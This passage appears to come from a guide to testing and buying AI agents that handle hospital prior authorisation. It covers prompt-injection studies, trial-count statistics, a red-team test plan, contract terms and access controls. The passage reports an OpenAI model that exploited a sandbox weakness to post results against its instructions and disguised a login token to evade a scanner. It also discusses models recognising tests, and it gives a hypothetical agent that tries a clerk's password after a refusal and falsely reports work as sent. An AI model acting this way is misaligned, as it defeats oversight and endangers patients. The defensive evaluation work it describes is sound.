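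Chen and colleagues' experiment is closer to the hospital's case. The success of an attack depended heavily on its goal. Across eight combinations of model and framework, hidden instructions to choose an expensive drug worked 31% to 93% of the time, and attacks on billing worked 11% to 89% of the time. Instructions to order an obviously unreasonable number of tests worked 0% to 36% of the time. An extra scan or a brand-name drug looks like a defensible clinical choice, so the agent has less reason to refuse. Chen and colleagues had first tuned their attacks on another agent, so these rates describe well-prepared attacks rather than the average malicious fax.

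Privacy results varied just as much. Attempts to make agents reveal unnecessary personal information succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 57% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, so privacy results for one model may not hold for another.

Even without trickery, the agents complied in 23% to 67% of cases when a user told them to prescribe a drug the patient was allergic to. The prior-authorisation agent can't prescribe, but it could ask an insurer to approve such a drug, so its tests should include a clerk's obviously mistaken request for one.

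An agent may take harmful actions before it refuses an attack. In the same platform's simulated law office, GPT-5.2 resisted 81 direct attacks under OpenAI's framework, but in 22% of those cases it had already taken harmful actions, such as sending emails. Under the OpenClaw framework, none of the failed attacks involved a harmful action. A tester who reads only the final message would record even the cases with harmful actions as successful refusals.

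A second agent that checks the first may add little protection if both read the same chart. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of medical systems with several agents, points out that text injected into the patient record reaches every agent at once. The two-part design for the prior-authorisation agent avoids this problem because its second component never sees the outside text.

Testers also need clinical knowledge to recognise a successful attack. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, notes that harmful medical output can keep a professional tone and include the usual disclaimers. A filter that looks for offensive or reckless language would miss it.

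### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent makes no wrong-patient error in 300 trials. If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate that a clean result still allows, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be close to 1%, or about three errors a day if it handles 300 requests daily. Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives this approximate upper limit, at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 0.1%, the hospital needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Any failure raises the limit.

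| Failures seen | Limit after 300 trials | Errors a day at that limit | Limit after 3,000 trials | Errors a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.0 | 0.10% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 4.7 | 0.16% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.3 | 0.21% | 0.6 |

Even 0.3 errors a day would be about 110 a year. These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower, but the hospital hasn't shown that it is.

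If the agent fails on trial 2,500 and the supplier changes the prompt to fix it, the count starts again, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the agent. Repeating only the failed case shows whether the fix works there, but not whether it changed the agent's behavior in other cases.

The trials must also be independent. If the hospital runs the agent 30 times on each of ten charts, but the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given chart, the 300 runs amount to ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Similarly, if all 3,000 requests reuse the same 50 spoiled faxes, they may test fax reading little better than 50 trials would, and 50 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to nearly 6%.

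Choosing test cases well can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that wrong-patient errors happen only when two patients have similar names, and that one request in 50 involves such patients. A random set of 300 requests would contain about six of these cases. If the hospital instead builds 300 similar-name cases and sees no failure, the upper limit on the error rate is 1% for those requests, or 0.02% for all requests. That limit is equivalent to one error in about 17 days. A random sample would need ten times as many trials to show a limit of even 0.1%. The calculation assumes that similar names are the only cause, so the hospital still needs to test ordinary cases to look for wrong-patient errors with other causes.

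### Attackers who adapt

None of these limits applies to a deliberate attacker. The formula assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, but an attacker looks for an input that the testers missed. When one attempt fails, the attacker can change it and try again.

*IterInject* (2026) reports that the standard attack prompts on the InjectAgent benchmark had almost no success against four models. An automated attacker that revised its attempts after each response succeeded in 33% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. A hospital that ran only the standard prompts would have seen almost no sign of this weakness.

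*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attempted 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some strategies worked across several model families. Even the lowest rate means one success in every 200 attempts, and a successful attacker can reuse what worked.

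A report of adversarial testing should state how many people attacked the agent, for how long, what they knew about it and whether they could see its responses. For example, it might say, "Two specialists with full knowledge of the prompt failed to redirect a request in five days." A score such as "99.7% secure" is uninformative without these details. Testers should also give the agent's program a malicious tool call directly, as if an injection had succeeded, and confirm that the program refuses it.

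### A test plan for the prior-authorisation agent

The hospital could divide 3,000 simulated runs as follows, with a different invented patient in each.

| Test | Runs | Set-up | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 1,800 | A realistic mix of drugs, scans, operations and insurers | Wrong form, wrong evidence or unnecessary attachments |
| Similar patients | 300 | A second chart shares a surname, a birth date or most of a record number | Any call that opens or uses the second chart |
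| Refused access | 300 | The EHR or the insurer's form denies a call that the agent wants to make | Any attempt to reach the same data by another route |
| Unfinishable requests | 300 | The evidence doesn't exist, or the insurer's form fails at the last step | Invented evidence, or a claim that the agent sent the request |
| Planted instructions | 300 | An outside letter asks for a new recipient, extra records, a costlier treatment or a false statement | Any step towards the instruction |

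All 3,000 runs count towards the measure of access beyond the task. If none contains an unnecessary call, the upper limit on the share of runs with such a call is about 0.1% for this mix of cases, which is harder than the hospital's real work.

The planted instructions should be written in clinical language, because *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agent security in healthcare, notes that such injections can sway treatment decisions or fabricate evidence. If the agent reads scanned faxes as images, some of the instructions should be in images too, since *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists pictures and file metadata among the places where attackers can hide them. The ordinary requests should also include a copy of each planted letter with the instruction removed. Without that copy, the hospital can't tell whether the agent asked for a costlier scan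 because of the instruction or would have done so anyway.

Grading takes the most time. A person who spent five minutes on each run would need 250 hours to read 3,000 of them. Simple rules can do much of the grading by comparing the patient number in every call with the one in the request, and every claim of "sent" with the insurer's stand-in form. In Ghafouri's study, a rule-based checker caught every wrong-patient action, skipped check and false report of completion, but none of the wrong clinical codes. Combining it with a majority vote of the six judge models raised overall detection to 97%.

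However, staff must check a judge model's warnings, and many can be false. If 1% of runs are faulty, only a quarter of the warnings from Ghafouri's best judge would be real. For 3,000 runs with 30 faults, that would mean about 100 warnings, which a person could check in under nine hours. Staff should also read a random sample of runs that raised no warning, perhaps another 100. A model tuned for medicine is not necessarily a good judge. MedGemma, one such model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses that the five general models all caught.

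Before relying on any grader, the hospital can test it by using Ghafouri's method on a small scale. Someone copies 50 correct runs, plants one error in each copy, and counts how many of the errors the grader finds. This takes a day or two and may keep the hospital from judging an agent error-free only because the grader missed its errors.

After the fixed tests, one or two people should spend at least a week attacking the simulated agent and changing their approach as they learn. Every attack that works goes into the fixed tests for future versions. The attackers should also try attacks that span several requests, such as text that the agent saves in its memory and obeys later.

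The hospital shouldn't average the results into one score, because the average can hide serious failures. Suppose there are 300 ordinary requests a day. An agent that completes 99% of them and sends another patient's records in the other 1% causes three privacy breaches a day. It still has a better task score than an agent that completes 92% and reports the other 8% as unfinished, which only leaves clerks 24 requests to do by hand.

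### What testing can miss

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. This makes good test results harder to trust, although recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour.

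Some of the precautions that make a simulation safe can also show the agent that it is being tested. Addresses that end in ".test", telephone numbers reserved for fiction and a prompt that mentions "the test health record" are strong hints. The hospital can remove a few of them safely, for example by using addresses under its own domain for the stand-in systems. It can also compare what the agent does in the simulation with what it does in shadow running, when it reads real charts. If the agent opens 11 documents per request in the simulation and 19 in the real EHR, the real charts may simply be messier, but staff should find out the reason before they rely on the simulated results.

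Behaviour can also change over long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had tested it before allowing limited internal use, but the tests missed several kinds of failure. In one case, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on said to submit them on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then posted the results on GitHub.

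In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model disguised the token to get past the scanner, and openly wrote that it was doing so. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long sessions.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged those they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, the company had seen no serious circumvention. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testing has to continue during limited use.

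Something similar to the Slack case could happen in a hospital. An insurer's web page may tell applicants to "upload the complete record", while the hospital's instructions limit the agent to relevant documents. Nobody is attacking the agent, but its instructions conflict, and following the insurer's would help it finish the task. The test plan should include this conflict.

Even a simple agent can have problems with long sessions if its program keeps one session open all day. Each request takes about a dozen calls, so 300 requests add up to about 3,600 calls, with the hospital's rules at the beginning. The best remedy is to start a new session for each request. If the product doesn't allow that, the hospital should test the agent over full-length days and compare the last 50 requests with the first 50.

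Finally, test results depend on the whole agent, not just the model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39% of billing and insurance tasks in one framework and 56% in another. With GPT-5.2, malicious requests from the user succeeded 71% of the time in one framework and 43% in another. Updates to a benchmark can also affect scores. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, the second version of MedAgentBench has a refined prompt, new tools for calculation and formatting, and a memory that adds instructions after each failure, so a model could score higher on it without being any better.

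The hospital therefore has to repeat its tests when it changes the prompt, the tools or a data connection, as well as when the supplier changes the model. After a material update, the Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to test on data that reflect current use and compare the results with the previous version and the supplier's published figures. A material decline in any measure should halt the update. Running all 3,000 cases for every small edit would be excessive. A set of 300 might be enough for a reworded instruction, provided staff remember that 300 cases without a failure are only weak evidence of safety.

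### Adversarial testing and small hospitals

For High and Critical agents, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends AI red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. It treats this as separate from an ordinary penetration test of the network. The testers should try to:

- manipulate the agent's output with crafted inputs or injected instructions
- get round its safety controls
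- make it produce harmful clinical recommendations
- extract patient data or training data, or reconstruct sensitive details of the training data from its answers
- reach data or systems beyond its authority.

The council wants this done before first use, after every material update and at least once a year. Hospitals should rate each finding by risk and track it until it is fixed. The recommendation doesn't cover agents in the Medium tier, so a generous score for the nurse's approval step could exempt the prior-authorisation agent from the test it most needs.

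A hospital can have its own qualified staff test the agent, hire a specialist firm or require the supplier to provide an independent report. The council suggests that hospitals with few resources rely mainly on the supplier's evidence and add targeted tests of local connections and prompt injection.

| Question | Who can answer it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent's account block forbidden actions? | The hospital | Try every forbidden action in the authority table with the agent's own login |
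| Does the agent cope with local forms, abbreviations and similar names? | The hospital | 300 varied runs on invented charts |
| Does it obey simple instructions in a fax or portal message? | The hospital | Plant them in the documents that the agent normally reads |
| Can a skilled attacker get through after repeated attempts? | A specialist firm, or the supplier's independent testers | A report on an attack by people who could revise their methods |
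| Can someone extract training data from the model? | The supplier or the model's developer | Independent test results for the exact model version |
| Does its behaviour change over long sessions? | The supplier, with a local check | Full-length test runs, then a simulated working day at the hospital |

An IT administrator with no knowledge of AI can do the first test on the supplier's test system in perhaps an afternoon. If any forbidden action works, the hospital has found a serious fault without running the model.

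Neighbouring hospitals could share the larger tests. Ten hospitals could each run 300 different cases and pool the results to get 3,000, but only if they all use the same model, prompt and tools. Each would still have to test its own EHR permissions.

An outside report helps only if it covers the product the hospital will run. A test of the underlying model in a chat window is weak evidence about the safety of an agent that can send documents to insurers, and a test of last year's version may not apply to this year's. If the supplier has no suitable report and the hospital can't pay for a test, the hospital can still use the agent to draft requests, provided the agent can't send or change anything and a clerk checks and submits each one.

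## Using evaluation results in procurement and contracts

Testing is worth paying for only if the results can change the hospital's purchasing decision. The hospital can reject the prior-authorisation agent, run a limited pilot, buy it with conditions or buy it outright. The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks assessors to recommend approval, conditional approval or rejection, and a pilot is in effect a conditional approval with an end date.

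Before testing, the hospital should agree which results lead to which decision. It should reject an agent that looks for a clerk's password when the EHR refuses a request. An agent that passes every simulated test should move to a pilot rather than straight to purchase, because nobody has yet seen it read real faxes. The hospital can accept an agent with conditions if it can block the fault by other means. For example, if the agent sometimes reports a request as sent after the insurer's site rejected it, the hospital can require the program to mark nothing as sent without the insurer's confirmation number. "Staff must check carefully" is a poor condition because nobody can tell whether staff are meeting it. The hospital should buy the agent outright only after a pilot without serious faults, and under a contract that lets the hospital keep testing.

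### What each kind of evidence is worth

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest for most of the hospital's questions.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's answers and demonstration | Which features exist and what the supplier will put in writing | Whether the answers are true; cases that the supplier didn't choose |
| Public benchmark | How models compare on the same tasks | The supplier's prompt and tools, the hospital's EHR, and whether the model trained on the questions |
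| General security audit, such as a SOC 2 Type II report | Whether the company's security controls worked over a set period | How the agent behaves |
| Independent test of the product | How a particular version stood up to skilled testers | Local permissions and forms; later versions |
| Tests on the hospital's own configuration | Whether this agent, with these permissions, keeps to the authority table | Rare failures, expert attackers and the next update |

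A supplier may claim that its agent never opens an unrelated chart. The supplier risks nothing by saying this unless the contract makes it a warranty. A benchmark score for the underlying model is weak evidence for this claim, because the supplier's own software determines which charts the model can request. An independent report may cover the claim, but for an agent connected to a different EHR. The hospital can find out within a minute whether its own EHR allows such access by logging in with the agent's account and trying to open an unrelated chart.

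The ranking of evidence can reverse for other questions. For prompt injection, a test using three hundred faxes written by the hospital's clerks is weaker evidence than a specialist's five-day attack on the same product. But a supplier that pays for several reports can choose which one to show, so the hospital should ask for every report from the past year and the list of findings that remain open.

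### From the first proposal to retirement

*Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026) announced the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide to purchased AI on 15 April. The council produced the guide partly because suppliers were not reporting risks such as leaks of training data. It divides a product's life into seven phases, numbered from 0.

| Phase | What the council asks for | For the prior-authorisation agent |
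|---|---|---|
| 0. Justify the use | A defined problem, the alternatives without AI, and criteria for success | Count the requests that ordinary software could send from coded data alone |
| 1. Assess the supplier | Questions about data, security, the model and subcontractors, in more depth for riskier products | Obtain independent test reports and ask which model the agent uses |
| 2. Negotiate the contract | Terms on data, updates, incidents, audits and liability | Write the security limits into the contract |
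| 3. Put it into use | An analysis of threats, tests outside production, training and a gradual rollout | Run the test plan, then the pilot |
| 4. Monitor it | Performance checks, tests after updates, periodic reassessment | Compare live results with the results at purchase |
| 5. Respond to incidents | Joint procedures and drills with the supplier | Practise stopping the agent with the supplier on the call |
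| 6. Retire it | 12 to 18 months' notice, return of data and proof of destruction | Close its accounts and move the work to clerks or a replacement |

A department that has already seen an impressive demonstration may be tempted to skip Phase 0. If 120 of the 300 daily requests need only a diagnosis code and a test result, ordinary software could handle them with no risk of prompt injection. The department would then have to justify an agent based on the other 180 requests alone.

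A hospital that followed the phases in order would sign the contract before testing the agent on its own systems. It can avoid this by signing a short evaluation agreement with no obligation to buy, or a contract that lets it leave without paying if the agent fails an acceptance test. The council recommends separate terms for pilots and production, but its sample wording requires the supplier's written approval for the move to production. A hospital should change that wording so that it alone decides whether to make the move.

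The supplier may promise 18 months' notice before retiring the agent, but the company that develops the underlying model can withdraw it sooner. The hospital can ask the supplier to pass on any withdrawal notice within a few days and to help test the replacement.

### Questions and terms for an agent

The council's guide contains more than 90 questions for suppliers, and a hospital that sends them all may get back a long set of assurances. For small hospitals and simple products, the council's governance guide shortens the list to 15 questions. Seven subjects matter most when the product can take actions.

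| Subject | Question for the supplier | Term to seek |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model, prompt and tools will run, and can you fix the version? | A named version that changes only with the hospital's approval |
| Subcontractors | Which companies run the model or handle patient data? | A full list, advance notice of changes and equivalent privacy duties for each |
| Logs | Can we export every tool call, including refused ones? | Export in a standard format, with a set retention period |
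| Patient data | What do you keep from prompts and outputs, and who can read it? | No training without written consent; deletion that covers logs, backups and any model containing the data |
| Changes | Can we test an update before it goes live? | 30 days' notice, or 72 hours for urgent security patches; a right to delay or reject; help with reversing an update |
| Incidents | What do you report, and how fast? | Two hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others, including out-of-scope actions that did no harm |
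| Right to test | May we attack the agent in a test environment? | Permission to test at any time and to share the results |

The notice periods for changes and incidents come from the council's sample clauses. Its governance guide allows more time, with up to 72 hours to report security breaches and compromised models. At 300 requests a day, the agent would handle about 25 requests in two hours and 900 in 72. The guide also accepts notice of a new model provider within 30 days of the change, by which time an untested model could have handled 9,000 requests. A new model is the change most likely to alter the agent's behaviour, so the hospital should insist on advance notice.

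The contract should start the deadline for reporting an incident at the first reasonable suspicion. Even a two-hour deadline is of little use if it starts when the supplier confirms the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognise that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. The contract should also require the supplier to look for signs of an incident, for example by reviewing refused calls every week.

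Two of the council's sample clauses could hinder testing. One forbids the customer from trying to extract the model, an attack that a red team may need to attempt. Another makes security assessments and performance benchmarks confidential, so the hospital might be unable to warn other hospitals that the agent opens the wrong charts. Both clauses need an exception for safety testing. The sample audit clause requires 30 days' notice, which works for inspecting a supplier's premises but is far too slow for checking an unannounced update.

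A right to reject updates may offer less protection than it seems to, because many suppliers run one version for all their customers and can't maintain an old one for a single hospital. A hospital using such a supplier needs the right to pause the service without paying for it, and to end the contract if the supplier can't fix the problem.

### Choosing between two suppliers

Two hypothetical suppliers offer the hospital a prior-authorisation agent. Supplier A's agent is more accurate and cheaper, while Supplier B's hands more requests back to clerks but takes fewer out-of-scope actions. Before anyone sees a score or a price, the hospital writes down its security limits and has the committee sign them, because people find reasons to relax a limit once they know which product it would exclude. The hospital then tests both agents with its 3,000-run plan.

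| Test | Limit | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions tried directly with the agent's account | All blocked | All blocked | All blocked |
| Use of a similar patient's chart, 300 runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another route after a refusal, 300 runs | 0 | **12** | 0 |
| Step towards a planted instruction, 300 runs | At most 3, with nothing sent | 2, nothing sent | 3, nothing sent |
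| False report of completion, 300 runs | At most 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary requests completed correctly, 1,800 runs | Compare only if the agent passes | 97% | 91% |
| Price per year | Compare only if the agent passes | $180,000 | $210,000 |

Supplier A fails because, in 12 of 300 runs, its agent tried a clerk's saved password after the EHR had refused the agent's own account. The blocks on forbidden actions apply only to the agent's account, so a working password would have let it bypass them. If the EHR refuses ten requests a day, that rate means an attempt every two or three days, or about 146 a year.

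Supplier A would have won on a weighted total anyway if the hospital had given accuracy 40% of the marks, security 40% and price 20%. In this example, security is scored as the average pass rate on the four 300-run tests, and price is scored in proportion to the cheaper bid.

| | Weight | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| Security | 40 | 39.5 | 39.8 |
| Price | 20 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
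| Total | 100 | **98.3** | **93.4** |

Supplier A lost less than half a mark for the 12 attempts to use a stolen password. Giving security more weight makes little difference, because nearly all of both suppliers' runs were clean. If price were left out, security would have to make up about 88% of the marks for Supplier B to score higher.

When hospitals rate their own AI governance, the Health Sector Coordinating Council takes the lowest of three scores as the overall result, so that strength in one area can't hide a gap in another. It also lets the committee approve a weighted average instead, but a hospital should not allow that option for a purchase.

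Choosing Supplier B costs more. Both agents send a faulty form in 2% of ordinary requests, but B's agent returns 7% unfinished, compared with 1% for A's, which leaves clerks with 18 more requests a day. At 15 minutes each and $30 an hour, the extra work costs about $49,000 a year, and B's higher price brings the total difference to about $79,000. Managers should see that figure because they have to decide whether avoiding an agent that tries other people's passwords is worth the money.

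Zero is a demanding limit, and a supplier could fairly ask whether the clerks would meet it. The hospital should check the clerks' access records in the same way. If they open the wrong chart once in 500 requests, a limit of one in 1,000 might be reasonable for the agent, although showing that the agent meets it would take many more runs. Using someone else's password is different because a clerk who did so would be breaking the rules rather than making a mistake.

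Supplier A can reapply if it changes its program to stop after a refusal, and the hospital can then test the new version from the beginning. Supplier B gets a pilot rather than a full contract, because its true failure rate could still be nearly 1% even with zero failures in 300 runs, and 2% of its forms are wrong. After the pilot, the hospital decides whether to buy.

### Testing again after a change

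The purchase decision applies to the version the hospital tested. The length of revalidation, which means repeating tests after a change, depends on what changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New underlying model, or a new version of it | All 3,000 runs and a fresh round of attacks |
| Reworded prompt | A varied set of 300 runs, including planted instructions |
| New tool or wider permission | Every forbidden action, refused access, planted instructions and the risk tier |
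| New source of text, such as portal messages | Planted instructions in that source, and similar patients |
| New insurer form | Ordinary and unfinishable requests that use the form |
| EHR upgrade | Every forbidden action and a sample of ordinary requests |
| Security patch that leaves the model alone | Settings, forbidden actions and a short run of ordinary requests |
| No change for a year | 300 new cases and current methods of attack |

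New tests are also needed after an incident or when someone publishes a new way of attacking agents. Under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's approach, material updates such as retrained models go to the governance committee, while staff with delegated authority can approve routine patches. This saves the committee time, provided that the hospital, not the supplier, decides which updates are routine.

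Updates can also undo the hospital's own settings. The council warns that major suppliers reset some custom settings to their defaults during large updates, and it calls checking them after every update "non-negotiable". An update might, for example, replace this agent's fixed list of insurers with a default that allows any recipient. The hospital can save a copy of the settings before each update and keep the agent paused afterwards until a script confirms that the settings match the copy, which would delay about a dozen requests if the pause lasted an hour.

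The safest way to update is to keep the old version in use while the new one runs in the test environment. If the new version passes, it can run in shadow mode for a few days and then take over one department. Before the switch, the hospital should set conditions for rolling back, such as any wrong recipient or a doubling of the requests that nurses reject.

Rolling back an update is harder than reinstalling ordinary software. The model's developer may have withdrawn the old version, or the old version may contain the weakness that the update fixed. The EHR or an insurer's form may also have changed since, so the council asks for a shorter round of tests even on a version that passed before.

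Urgent patches leave little time for testing. With 72 hours' notice, a hospital that has automated most of its grading might finish the full test plan. A hospital that can't finish in time can install the patch and let the agent prepare drafts, with sending switched off, until the tests are complete.

If no acceptable version of the agent is available, staff have to handle the requests themselves. At 15 minutes each, 300 requests a day take 75 hours, or about ten full-time staff. A hospital that has moved all those staff to other jobs can't in practice pause the agent, even if its contract allows it. The council recommends testing the manual procedure at least once a year and warns that staff can lose skills they no longer use. A hospital might keep enough trained people to handle urgent requests, perhaps a fifth of the total, and accept a backlog for the rest.

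### Suppliers that change the model silently or refuse testing

A hospital may not notice that a supplier has changed the model. Some developers offer a model under both a general name, which they later point to a newer version, and a dated name, which always refers to the same version. The contract should specify the dated name, and the agent's program should record the version identifier returned with each response. The hospital can also run the same 20 invented requests every morning. If the agent suddenly makes 18 calls for a request that used to need 12, the hospital should ask the supplier why.

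When the hospital discovers an unannounced change, it should stop the agent from sending and find out when the change happened. If it happened two weeks earlier, the untested version has handled 4,200 requests. Staff could begin their review with those that involved outside documents, refusals or patients with similar names. The agent can resume sending once the new version has passed the tests.

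The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests letting the hospital terminate the contract if the supplier changes an AI component without consent and the change increases risk. The hospital would have to prove the increase, which could take months of argument. A clause that treats any unapproved change as a breach is easier to enforce. For a first breach that did no harm, the hospital might accept a written explanation and free retesting, since replacing a supplier disrupts patients' care.

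Suppliers can have good reasons for refusing a test. A simulated attack on a shared service might slow it down for other hospitals or expose their data, and a detailed report could help a competitor. A separate test copy, agreed testing hours and a confidentiality agreement with an exception for safety findings would address most of these concerns. A supplier that still refuses could provide a recent independent report on the exact product and let the hospital test its own account permissions.

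If the supplier refuses all of this, the hospital should not let the agent send anything. The product may still be safe, but the hospital would have only the supplier's word for it. The decision is more awkward when the EHR supplier has added an agent to software the hospital already uses, because few hospitals would replace their EHR over one feature. They can still switch the feature off, and the council's short questionnaire asks every supplier to confirm that customers can safely do so.

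### Costs, duplication and suppliers that learn the tests

This testing may be too expensive for a small hospital. Suppose building the stand-in systems, running the tests and grading the results takes 280 hours at $75 an hour, or $21,000. A hospital with 25 beds and one IT administrator has neither the staff time nor the skills. If 100 small hospitals did the work separately, they would spend $2.1 million, mostly to learn the same facts about the same product. Suppliers would also have to answer 100 sets of questions and would pass on the cost.

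A shared assurance service could run the tests common to all hospitals once. For illustration, if one thorough test cost $60,000 and each hospital then spent 20 hours checking its own permissions and forms, the total would be $210,000, a tenth of the cost of testing separately. Sharing would still save money even if these figures were far off. Small hospitals could also negotiate as a group, since a supplier that ignores one of them may listen to 100. The Health Sector Coordinating Council gives small hospitals a shorter list of clauses to press for, covering training on patient data, subcontractors, incident notice, updates, evidence for audits and the return of data.

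A shared report would have to expire whenever the product changed. A tester paid by suppliers has a reason to please them, while a tester paid by hospitals may struggle if many of them wait for others to pay. Member hospitals could share a fixed subscription, and the testing service could choose which products to test and publish failures as well as passes.

Suppliers may also tune their agents to known tests. A supplier that receives the 12 failed cases can add an instruction for each and pass next time, without changing how the agent responds to other refusals. Hiding the cases may keep them secret for only one use, because the agent's model usually runs on computers outside the hospital, where the supplier may be able to read every test as it happens.

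The contract can forbid suppliers to train on test cases. For this, the hospital should rely on the council's commercial clause on "Customer Data", which includes everything the hospital puts into the system. The council's sample terms for patient data cover only protected health information, and an invented chart contains none.

New test cases are the better protection against suppliers training an agent to pass specific examples. Testers can keep the same kinds of problem but change the patients, documents and wording each time, then compare results on old and new cases. If an agent passes 99% of the old cases and 90% of the new ones, the supplier has probably fixed only the old examples, leaving the underlying fault in place. Similar scores on both would suggest a real improvement, even if the supplier had trained on the old cases.

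### Rules and assurance schemes in late 2026

No major US scheme yet does this job for agents. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has launched a certification for the responsible use of AI. It is voluntary and doesn't certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification, after a review of its oversight, privacy, staff training and other practices. A certified hospital is more likely to ask good questions about an agent, but its certification isn't evidence that any agent it bought is safe.

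Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification is open to small rural hospitals as well as large systems, and that the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group, released governance playbooks alongside it. URAC, another accrediting body, had planned its own healthcare AI accreditation for the third quarter of 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration probably won't have reviewed a prior-authorisation agent either, because US law generally excludes software for administrative tasks such as claims processing from the definition of a medical device.

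The UK's medicines and medical devices regulator (MHRA) set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. Of the 761 respondents to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The commission published its recommendations on 10 September. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026) compares the commission's main idea to the L-plates on a learner driver's car: new AI models would work under close supervision until they were shown to be safe enough for fuller authorisation. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers and a way for the public to look up a device's safety information.

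Two of its proposals resemble the hospital's plan. According to HTN, it proposes early use with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, and letting manufacturers get planned changes authorised in advance. None of this is in force, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says the government will respond separately. The proposals on monitoring and safety information concern medical devices, so they might not cover an agent that handles only paperwork.

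The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, but has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cooley. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards first, and work on those continues, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, but a hospital would need legal advice on whether an AI agent that handles insurance counts as one. The duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot has applied since August 2026, so it already affects agents that write to patients.

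An update can also change a product's legal position in the EU. Cooley explains that high-risk systems on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new duties if their design remains materially unchanged, but a significant change after that date brings the full duties. European hospitals should therefore ask suppliers to state in writing, with each major update, whether it triggers those duties.

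## Giving agents the least access that the task needs

A hospital is better protected if its EHR blocks an agent from opening unrelated charts than if the supplier only promises in a contract that the agent won't open them. Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. An agent's accounts are non-human identities, a term that also covers the keys, tokens and certificates that software uses to log in.

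### One request, from the order to the chart

When a doctor orders a scan of a patient's lower back, the order adds a request to the prior-authorisation agent's queue. The agent's program then needs access to that patient's chart in the EHR. Many EHRs grant this access through SMART on FHIR. SMART (Substitutable Medical Applications, Reusable Technologies) defines how software gets permission to make FHIR calls. It builds on OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" buttons.

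HL7's *SMART App Launch* (2023) describes two routes. (HL7 is the standards body that publishes both FHIR and SMART.) In one, a person opens the app and delegates some of their own permissions to it. The other, called Backend Services, is for software that runs without a user, such as an agent that works through a queue overnight. Under HL7's *Backend Services*, the scan request would go through these steps:

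1. **Registration.** The hospital does this once. It creates a pair of matching keys, leaves the private key with the agent's program and gives the public key to the EHR's authorisation server. It also records there the most that the agent may ever ask for.
2. **Proof of identity.** The program writes a short statement of who it is and signs it with the private key. The server checks the signature with the public key. Each statement works only once, and the private key never crosses the network.
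3. **Request for access.** Along with the statement, the program sends the scopes it wants for this job. The server checks that they fall within what the hospital registered.
4. **Token.** The server returns an access token, a list of the scopes it has granted and the token's lifetime. HL7 recommends 300 seconds and advises against going higher. A program that needs longer asks for a new token.
5. **Call.** The program attaches the token to each call for data. The EHR must check every time that the token hasn't expired and that its scopes cover the record.

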